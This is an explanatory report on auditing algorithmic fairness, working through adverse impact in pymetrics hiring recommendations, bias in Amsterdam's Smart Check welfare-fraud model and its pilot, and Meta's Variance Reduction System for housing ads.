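|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

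The 25.9% is a share of applications, while the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black applicants was 30.7%. Most of these applicants did not lose a recommendation because of the disparity. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation. For Asian applicants, the corresponding shortfall was 29,320 applications.

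Adverse impact was even more concentrated for combinations of groups, which the 2021 audit left out. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them.

To count as adverse impact, a position needed both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. For the second condition, Bommasani and colleagues used a z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

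Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.1, so the position shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 50 applicants in each group, z is 1.5 and the position doesn't show adverse impact.

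Even if no real differences existed, about 39 of the 772 tests (5%) would give a significant result by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Each rank has its own limit, such as 0.065% for the 10th smallest p-value and 0.65% for the 100th. The procedure finds the last p-value that meets its limit and counts that test and all those before it as significant. This reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82.

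Chance may still have inflated the results slightly, because the comparison group at each position is whichever group happened to have the highest selection rate. But chance can't explain the overall pattern, since Hispanic applicants were almost as numerous as Black applicants and faced adverse impact at only 6 positions.

The test can also miss disparities at positions with few applicants. The 82 positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, more than twice the average. This is partly why they make up 10.6% of positions but 25.9% of applications.

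Race was missing for 60% of applicants. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, so some of the data is probably missing because employers didn't allow the question, not because applicants declined to answer. As a result, the 10.6% of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants is a share of only the 772 positions with enough data. If none of the other 974 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, the share would be 4.7%. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low, because complete data would add affected positions and applicants. The ratios at individual positions could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

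The study measures recommendations rather than hiring decisions, so an employer could still have interviewed someone the model rejected. Bommasani and colleagues think this was unlikely because positions received 2,404 applications on average. They had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not calculate true positive rates or tell whether an employer could defend a model as necessary for its business.

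### How pooling hides a disparity

Here is an invented example in which two jobs have opposite disparities:

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 45 (45%) | 0.75 (white) |
| Finance job | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 165 (55%) | 0.55 (Black) |
| Both together | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 1.00 |

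The selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are equal across groups. The warehouse model's higher selection rate for Black applicants doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that a group faces in every job. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, and the finance model recommends 30% and 40%. Both ratios are 0.75. With the applicant numbers from the table, the pooled rates are 52.5% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, because most Black applicants chose the job with the higher selection rates.

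Pooling can also cause the opposite error. If each model treats both groups the same, but one group mostly applies for jobs with low selection rates, the pooled ratio can fall below 0.8.

In the pymetrics data, much of the masking came from averaging positions with adverse impact together with the rest. At the 82 positions with adverse impact, the selection rate for Black applicants was about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. Spread over all applications by Black applicants, that gap shrinks to 7 points. Grouping similar jobs also hid adverse impact. In management jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 5 of the 34 positions had adverse impact.

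Bommasani and colleagues argue for analysing each position separately because the federal guidelines concern individual jobs, which are also what people apply for. Guidance on New York City's audit law, however, appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers. Pooled figures are still useful for comparing a vendor's overall effect on different groups, but they can't show that each of its models is fair.

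pymetrics maintained that all its models complied with the four-fifths rule. Its researchers had published a pooled analysis that found no disparity large enough to call for scrutiny, and the pooled figures in the 2026 study agree with it. The company's *Understanding Your Assessment* adds that an outside firm, BABL AI, audits the tool every year under New York City's law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

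### Why models that passed the check could still fail

The unit of analysis explains why pymetrics' published figures look so different from the 2026 results. Bommasani and colleagues showed this by obtaining both results from the same records. But the company had tested each model separately, so the unit of analysis doesn't explain why models that passed the check before release had adverse impact later. The study doesn't identify the reason, so the explanations below are inferences.

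The most plausible explanation is that applicants differed from the reference group. Suppose a model recommends 60% of people with experience in finance and 40% of those without it, regardless of race. If half the people of each race in the reference group have such experience, the model recommends 50% of each race, and the impact ratio is 1. Now suppose 90% of the white applicants for a particular job have experience in finance, but only 20% of the Black applicants do. The model recommends 58% of the white applicants and 44% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. Balancing the reference group by race doesn't prevent this, because the applicants of each race can still differ from the people of that race in the reference group.

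pymetrics also used many models for more than one position. The records cover 1,746 positions but only 555 models, about three positions per model. A model could therefore pass one check and then meet several different groups of applicants.

Different cut-offs are another possible explanation. The company tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles, while the study used a score of 0.5. If that score corresponds to the 50th percentile of the reference group, about half of similar applicants should pass. On average, 58% of applicants to a position passed, which suggests that either the cut-offs were different or the applicants differed from the reference group. Some employers also divided scores into other categories, so the disparities they saw may not match those in the study.

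Finally, some models may not have gone through the check that Wilson and colleagues examined. Their findings apply to the standard procedure in the summer of 2020, but the records cover four years and may include models that pymetrics customised for particular employers.

An auditor with the original reference groups could test these explanations by rerunning the affected models on those groups with a cut-off of 0.5. If a model failed, the likely cause would be the choice of cut-off or a faulty original check. If it passed, the applicants probably differed from the reference group.

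The company's yearly tests should have caught many of the failures. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes an internal guide with instructions for staff to analyse each position and location separately and to check both the impact ratio and statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues did a similar analysis, but they combined all the applications to a position over the whole period, so their study can't show whether the company noticed a disparity and replaced the model.

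### The same applicant at several employers

Separate figures for each position can still miss a problem for people who apply to several employers. Because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, a poor result can count against someone repeatedly. In some cases, different employers also used the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with less than 0.1% under the same assumption. The 4% figure is less certain because only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so it represents about 21 people.

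For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that relying on a single vendor may cause the additional rejections in the pymetrics data.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the analysis of impact ratios. The earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally attractive to employers, but real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with separate hiring procedures would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without data on applicants' ability, the study can't separate repeated rejections due to differences in ability from those due to the shared vendor.

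Applying more widely would have helped applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained complete results for 939 of them. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed applicants with overlapping job choices, it took 25 applications to reduce the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

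## A pilot on live cases: welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a machine learning model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city first tested the model without consequences for applicants and corrected a bias it found. When it then used the corrected model on live applications, a bias appeared in the opposite direction. Outsiders can rarely follow a public system through all these stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are comparatively few.

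Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust these totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

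### What the model learned from

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of those it flagged.

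Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56. According to Amsterdam's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, an employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, and a person always made the final decision on the benefit.

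The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had picked out these cases as suspicious, so more than half had the label "investigation-worthy". Normally, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If staff had wrongly applied the label more often to people without Dutch nationality, the model could have learned to do the same.

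### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city wanted to equalise the false positive share across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that needless investigations harm applicants, so no group should bear more than its share of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did not need investigating, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

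A city can also calculate the false positive share by investigating only the people it flags, which isn't enough for the false positive rate.

These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | How to compute it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
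| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants.

The base rate here is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation. The table doesn't include it, but the last two rows determine it, because:

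false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The base rate was 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.70 / 25.86) and 60% for non-Dutch applicants (1 − 17.68 / 43.88). Both are close to the rate in the training data and far above 7%, so this sample probably contained a much higher share of suspicious cases than ordinary applications do.

The formula also shows two weaknesses in the city's criterion. One is that equal false positive shares don't protect honest applicants equally. If the share were 15% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

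The other is that the share changes with the base rate, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If the base rate among Dutch applicants fell from 47% to 7% and the false positive rate stayed at 28%, the false positive share would rise from 15% to 26%. A model that satisfies the criterion in one population may therefore violate it in another, as with demographic parity.

### The first test and the reweighting

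The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

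The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the bias against people with a non-Western nationality, the city reweighted the training data:

1. It divided the past cases into four sets by nationality (Western or non-Western) and label (investigation-worthy or not).
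2. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy Western cases and less to investigation-worthy non-Western ones.
3. Among cases that were not investigation-worthy, it did the reverse.
4. It trained the model again, so that mistakes on cases with more weight counted for more.

The usual formula for such weights divides the number of cases a set would contain if nationality and label were unrelated by the number it actually contains. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, of which 51% are investigation-worthy:

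| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western and 60% of the non-Western cases in the training data are labelled investigation-worthy. After weighting, both figures are 51%, so the model gains less from using other characteristics as stand-ins for nationality. But weighting equalises these shares in the training data, not the false positive shares of the finished model. It doesn't guarantee that the model meets the city's criterion, so the city had to test this.

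In that test, the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct any other bias. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

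Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model that is fair to migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the city's register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

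The bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main task, because it increased the number of investigations and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those that caseworkers used to flag.

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If so, the caseworkers' results come from earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

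Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a Lighthouse Reports page by the same reporters, dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal, because the reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the test. Something else must have differed between the test and the pilot. The gender results support this, because the bias against men also reversed even though the city had not tried to correct it.

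The applicants may have been different. A change in their other characteristics is a more plausible explanation than a fall in base rates, because it could alter the error rates themselves. A fall in base rates alone would probably have had the opposite effect. Suppose the reweighted model had a false positive share of 15% in both groups, with the base rates calculated above, 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates fell to 7% and the error rates stayed the same, the shares would be 26% for Dutch and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. With a base rate of 7%, Dutch applicants would fare worse only if the base rate for non-Dutch applicants were above 29%.

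Inconsistent labels could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose the model flags 100 women and 100 men from equally large groups, and half of each deserve investigation. If staff wrongly clear five women who deserved investigation and confirm the flags of five men who didn't, they record 55 false positives among women and 45 among men. Women then appear to be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers' errors had followed the same pattern as the pilot's, which would make sense if staff tended to clear women and Dutch nationals more readily. But staff also judged the cases in the first test, so this explanation works only if they judged differently during the pilot.

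Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. If half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, an ordinary application with a score of 0.56 has about a 9% chance of deserving it. The reporters think the city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that the low cut-off doesn't explain the reversed bias. It could still have contributed, because two groups can have equal false positive shares at one cut-off and different shares at another.

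Finally, the gap could be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. That is a relative difference of 22%, but only 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If both shares were twice as high, the difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but further checks could have been. The city could have used the pilot's records to recalculate the gaps at higher cut-offs, since raising the cut-off only removes flags and staff had already judged all the flagged cases. It could have tested the labels by asking other investigators to judge the same cases without knowing the applicant's gender or nationality. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months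 of testing. At the same rate of applications, a year of data would have halved the margin of error.

Investigating a random sample of all applications would have revealed the base rates. In Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, such a sample showed that women made no more mistakes in benefit applications than men, so a difference in base rates could not explain why the Swedish model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Nobody can make this check for Amsterdam, because the city mostly investigated applications that a caseworker or the model had flagged as suspicious.

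### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Reweighting reduced the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, it is mathematically guaranteed that narrowing the gap in false positive rates will widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both.

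This is stronger than the impossibility theorem, which rules out closing certain gaps completely but doesn't prevent all of them from shrinking. The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had ignored a random fifth of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. Suppose it had then also found a way to correctly flag another 5 out of every 100 Dutch applicants. The gaps between the groups, in percentage points, would have been:

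| Measure | First model | After ignoring a fifth of non-Dutch flags | After also adding correct Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The first change narrows three gaps and leaves the fourth unchanged, and the two changes together narrow all four. A city could hardly justify ignoring flags based on an applicant's nationality, but the example shows that narrowing all four gaps at once is mathematically possible.

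The city's criterion is compatible with equal false discovery rates. The false positive share is the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so two groups with the same selection rate and false discovery rate also have the same false positive share. For example, a model could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of the people it flags in each, which gives both groups a share of 14%. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rates would still differ, at 26% and 35%.

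The false discovery gap therefore grew because of this particular correction, not because the growth was mathematically necessary. The same applies to the wider gap for parents, which Lighthouse Reports also describes as part of an unavoidable trade-off.

### What the city concluded

De Koning said the city stopped because it could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

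The register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still contains the claims the city made before the pilot. The city claimed that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and recognises suspicious applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the claim about recognising suspicious applications and cast doubt on the claim about equal treatment.

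Accounts of the public consultation also differ. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, with valuable input. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

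After the pilot, the city returned to a process that it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision for this reason. The pilot showed that the model wasn't good enough to adopt, but it didn't show that caseworkers were fairer.

### Dutch policy since the pilot

The Netherlands was already wary of such systems after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Partly in response, the government set up a state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the commission called on the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling, which means selecting people for checks on the basis of patterns in data. It recommended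 checking people at random or checking everyone instead.

The commission also doubts that technical corrections such as reweighting are enough. It cites Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which found that statistical fairness methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination but can't establish or remedy discrimination on their own. Under Dutch law, a difference between groups may be permissible if it serves a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means, and no fairness measure can determine whether it does.

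Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, goes further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that random checks are at least as effective as profiling. The Amsterdam figures don't support this if effectiveness means finding problems. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random checks would uncover about three cases of fraud, while caseworkers' investigations found some kind of problem in up to half of cases. The commission's stronger arguments are that random checks don't single out any group and that they may deter people who would otherwise expect never to be checked.

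Others would allow profiling under strict conditions. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on re-examining welfare payments, the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit recommends combining explainable models with random samples. A draft national standard, open for consultation since March 2026, would require public bodies to hold a trial in practice and get an independent audit before adopting a profiling algorithm. Such a trial can reveal failures like that of Smart Check, which passed its bias test on past applications and failed only in live use.

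On 16 June, the lower house of parliament rejected *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026), a motion asking the government to carry out the commission's recommendations, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026). The same day, it adopted a motion for as many public bodies as possible to apply a discrimination test to their work. In a letter of 10 July, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties said the government plans to respond to the profiling report and the commission's final report together.

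## Tests from outside a running platform: Meta's housing ads

In Amsterdam, reporters depended on the city to run their tests. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doesn't give outsiders access to its advertising algorithms, but anyone can buy an ad and see roughly who receives it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a fairness system that Meta had built under a settlement with the US government. The system met its fairness target in most of their tests, but the ads reached fewer people.

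### The 2022 settlement

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in housing advertisements. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in the first federal case over algorithmic bias under the act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The department objected to three practices:

- Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics such as race and sex.
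- It offered a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, partly on the basis of these characteristics.
- Its algorithms also relied partly on them to decide who in the chosen audience would see an ad.

The two sides settled at once. Meta withdrew the tool for housing ads and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case. To address the third practice, Meta had to build a new system, which it called the Variance Reduction System. A court would oversee the settlement until June 27, 2026.

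### Why fair advertisers can produce an unfair result

Banning discriminatory targeting doesn't guarantee that an ad reaches groups equally, because ads compete for the same people. Dwork and Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that an advertising system can be unfair even when each advertiser behaves fairly.

Suppose a jobs advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for one space on each person's screen. The jobs advertiser bids for half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men. The household-goods advertiser bids for people who are likely to buy its products, and in this invented example these are 60% of the women and 20% of the men. It pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. If the bids are independent, a person's chance of seeing the jobs ad is:

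(1 − chance of a household-goods bid) × chance of a jobs bid

The chance that a qualified person sees the jobs ad is 40% × 50% = 20% for women and 80% × 50% = 40% for men. Qualified men are twice as likely to see it, even though the jobs advertiser treated both groups the same and the household-goods advertiser treated equally likely buyers the same.

Dwork and Ilvento use individual fairness and measure how similar people are separately for each task. They prove that for practically any two tasks, there are decision rules that are fair on their own but unfair when the tasks compete, however the platform settles ties. The problem also occurs in practice. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, recount that Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that gender-neutral ads for science and technology careers reached more men because women were more expensive to reach.

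In Dwork and Ilvento's simplest remedy, the platform picks an advertiser at random before looking at the bids. If each advertiser has an equal chance, 25% of women and 25% of men see the jobs ad. But more ad spaces stay empty. The share of women who see one of the two ads falls from 80% to 55%, and the share of men falls from 60% to 35%.

Fair decisions can also produce an unfair result when several organisations judge the same people for the same purpose. Suppose two employers each accept 75% of the qualified applicants in two groups. In one group, everyone has a 75% chance with each employer. In the other, half the people are certain to be accepted by each employer and half have a 50% chance. If everyone applies to both employers, 94% of the first group but only 88% of the second get at least one offer. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) found similar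 failures among competing firms whose classifiers each satisfy equal opportunity. How much fairness is lost depends on how correlated the classifiers are and how much their data overlap.

### Measuring who sees an ad

Meta's system doesn't try to make each component fair. It measures who saw an ad after all the competition and tries to correct the result, whatever caused it, as Meta (2023) explained when it launched the system. The measurement counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on someone's screen, and compares two ratios:

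- The delivery ratio is a group's share of the ad's impressions.
- The eligible ratio is the share the group would have if the ad followed the general pattern of advertising on Meta. To calculate it, Meta takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria and counts all the ads they saw in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. The group's share of those impressions is its eligible ratio.

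The eligible ratio can differ from a group's share of the eligible people. If 100 men and 100 women are eligible, and the men saw 20 ads each and the women 30, the eligible ratio is 40% for men and 60% for women.

The variance of an ad, which is unrelated to variance in statistics, is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women:

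variance = ½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

This means that moving 10% of the impressions from women to men would remove the difference.

Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues gave two reasons for this baseline in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023): the eligible audience doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms, and it still reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach. They add that the criterion resembles equal opportunity if people who fit the advertiser's targeting count as qualified for the ad, and demographic parity if they don't.

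The settlement's targets concern coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is below a limit. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets and Meta's results for May to August 2024 were:

| Limit on variance | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

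The targets rose in stages. The first row's target went from 82.6% in April 2023 to 91.7% that December, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

A variance of 10% can be a large disparity. In the example above, men received two thirds as many impressions as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if this were a hiring decision. The limit is even weaker for small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10%, an ad that no Black user sees can have a variance of exactly 10% and still comply.

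### Adjusting the bids

When a space for an ad becomes available, Meta holds an auction among the ads that could fill it. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, and that Meta estimates 2% of men and 1% of women will respond. The ad's total value is then 0.25 for men and 0.15 for women. Against a rival ad with a total value of 0.20, it wins the auctions to be shown to men and loses the auctions to be shown to women.

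The new system multiplies the bid. Doubling the bid for the women raises their value to 0.25, so they see the ad too. Halving it for the men instead lowers their value to 0.15, so nobody sees the ad.

The component that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the person's behaviour on Meta's platforms and an indication of which groups the ad has underserved so far, but not anyone's gender or race. It has learned from past auctions which people are likely to bring the ratios closer together. One version handles gender and another race, and if their outputs differ, the system doesn't raise the bid. Meta calculates the group totals from users' stated gender and from race estimated with BISG, and adds random noise to protect privacy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, however, that if the system works, its effect is the same as if it used gender and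 race directly.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system for two weeks on live ads, comparing them with a control group. The share of ads with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for gender and 54% for race. In their simulations, the reductions had been 92% and 68%. They attribute the difference to delays and other overhead in the live system and to the simulator's imperfect model of the auctions. A version that could only raise bids reduced the share in live tests by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

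Correcting a group's total doesn't ensure that everyone in the group benefits. Dwork and Ilvento describe a jobs advertiser that raises its bids for women to make up for competition from a household-goods advertiser. Suppose half of the women are new mothers, for whom the household-goods advertiser will outbid anyone. If the jobs ad reaches half of the men and all the women who aren't new mothers, it reaches men and women at equal rates, but no new mother sees it. Meta's adjustments could have the same effect, because the system measures only the total for women.

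Measuring gender and race separately can also miss unequal delivery. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, who all use the platform equally. An ad shown only to Black men and white women would have zero variance for both gender and race. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises the system for ignoring such combinations and other characteristics such as disability and national origin.

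### What the reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify that Meta met the targets. The reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays. The Justice Department agreed to the choice.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth review, concluded that Meta had exceeded every target. Guidehouse calculated variance and coverage from the impression counts that Meta supplied for each housing ad, and got exactly the same results as Meta. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but can't show whether the counts were right.

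Guidehouse also tested the steps that come before the totals, using artificial data because it had no data on individual users. In these tests, Meta's method of sampling eligible users introduced no bias. Coverage depended on how high a BISG probability had to be before Meta assigned someone to a race, but Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice. It also calculated how much undersized samples and missing impressions could have inflated the real results, and found the effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten the targets.

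The reviewer did not run its own ads or receive any information about costs. Imana and colleagues argue that a reviewer should run test ads, because otherwise it has few ways to check Meta's counts.

### The same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label, because Meta applies its system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, which they expected or suspected Meta would deliver unevenly.

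The researchers ran 36 pairs, using six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences for each. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their region. The researchers chose Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, so they could infer viewers' race from their region.

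The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was little gender variance to correct, since it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

Meta keeps the eligible ratio secret, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery ratio of the ads with the system switched on, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, because it assumes the system hits its target on average. But a separate estimate, based on the number of voters Meta could match to accounts, gave almost the same figures (43% and 45%), so the result is probably sound.

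On average, the system also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.0%. The researchers showed the two copies of each ad to different audiences to keep the copies from competing, so some of the difference in a single pair could come from other advertisers' bids. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem. Both effects may be smaller for ordinary housing ads, because several of the test ads needed unusually large corrections.

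Meta also applies the system voluntarily to employment and credit ads, where it has no legal targets to meet. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad:

| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's correction is much weaker where the settlement doesn't apply.

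### Three weaknesses in the terms

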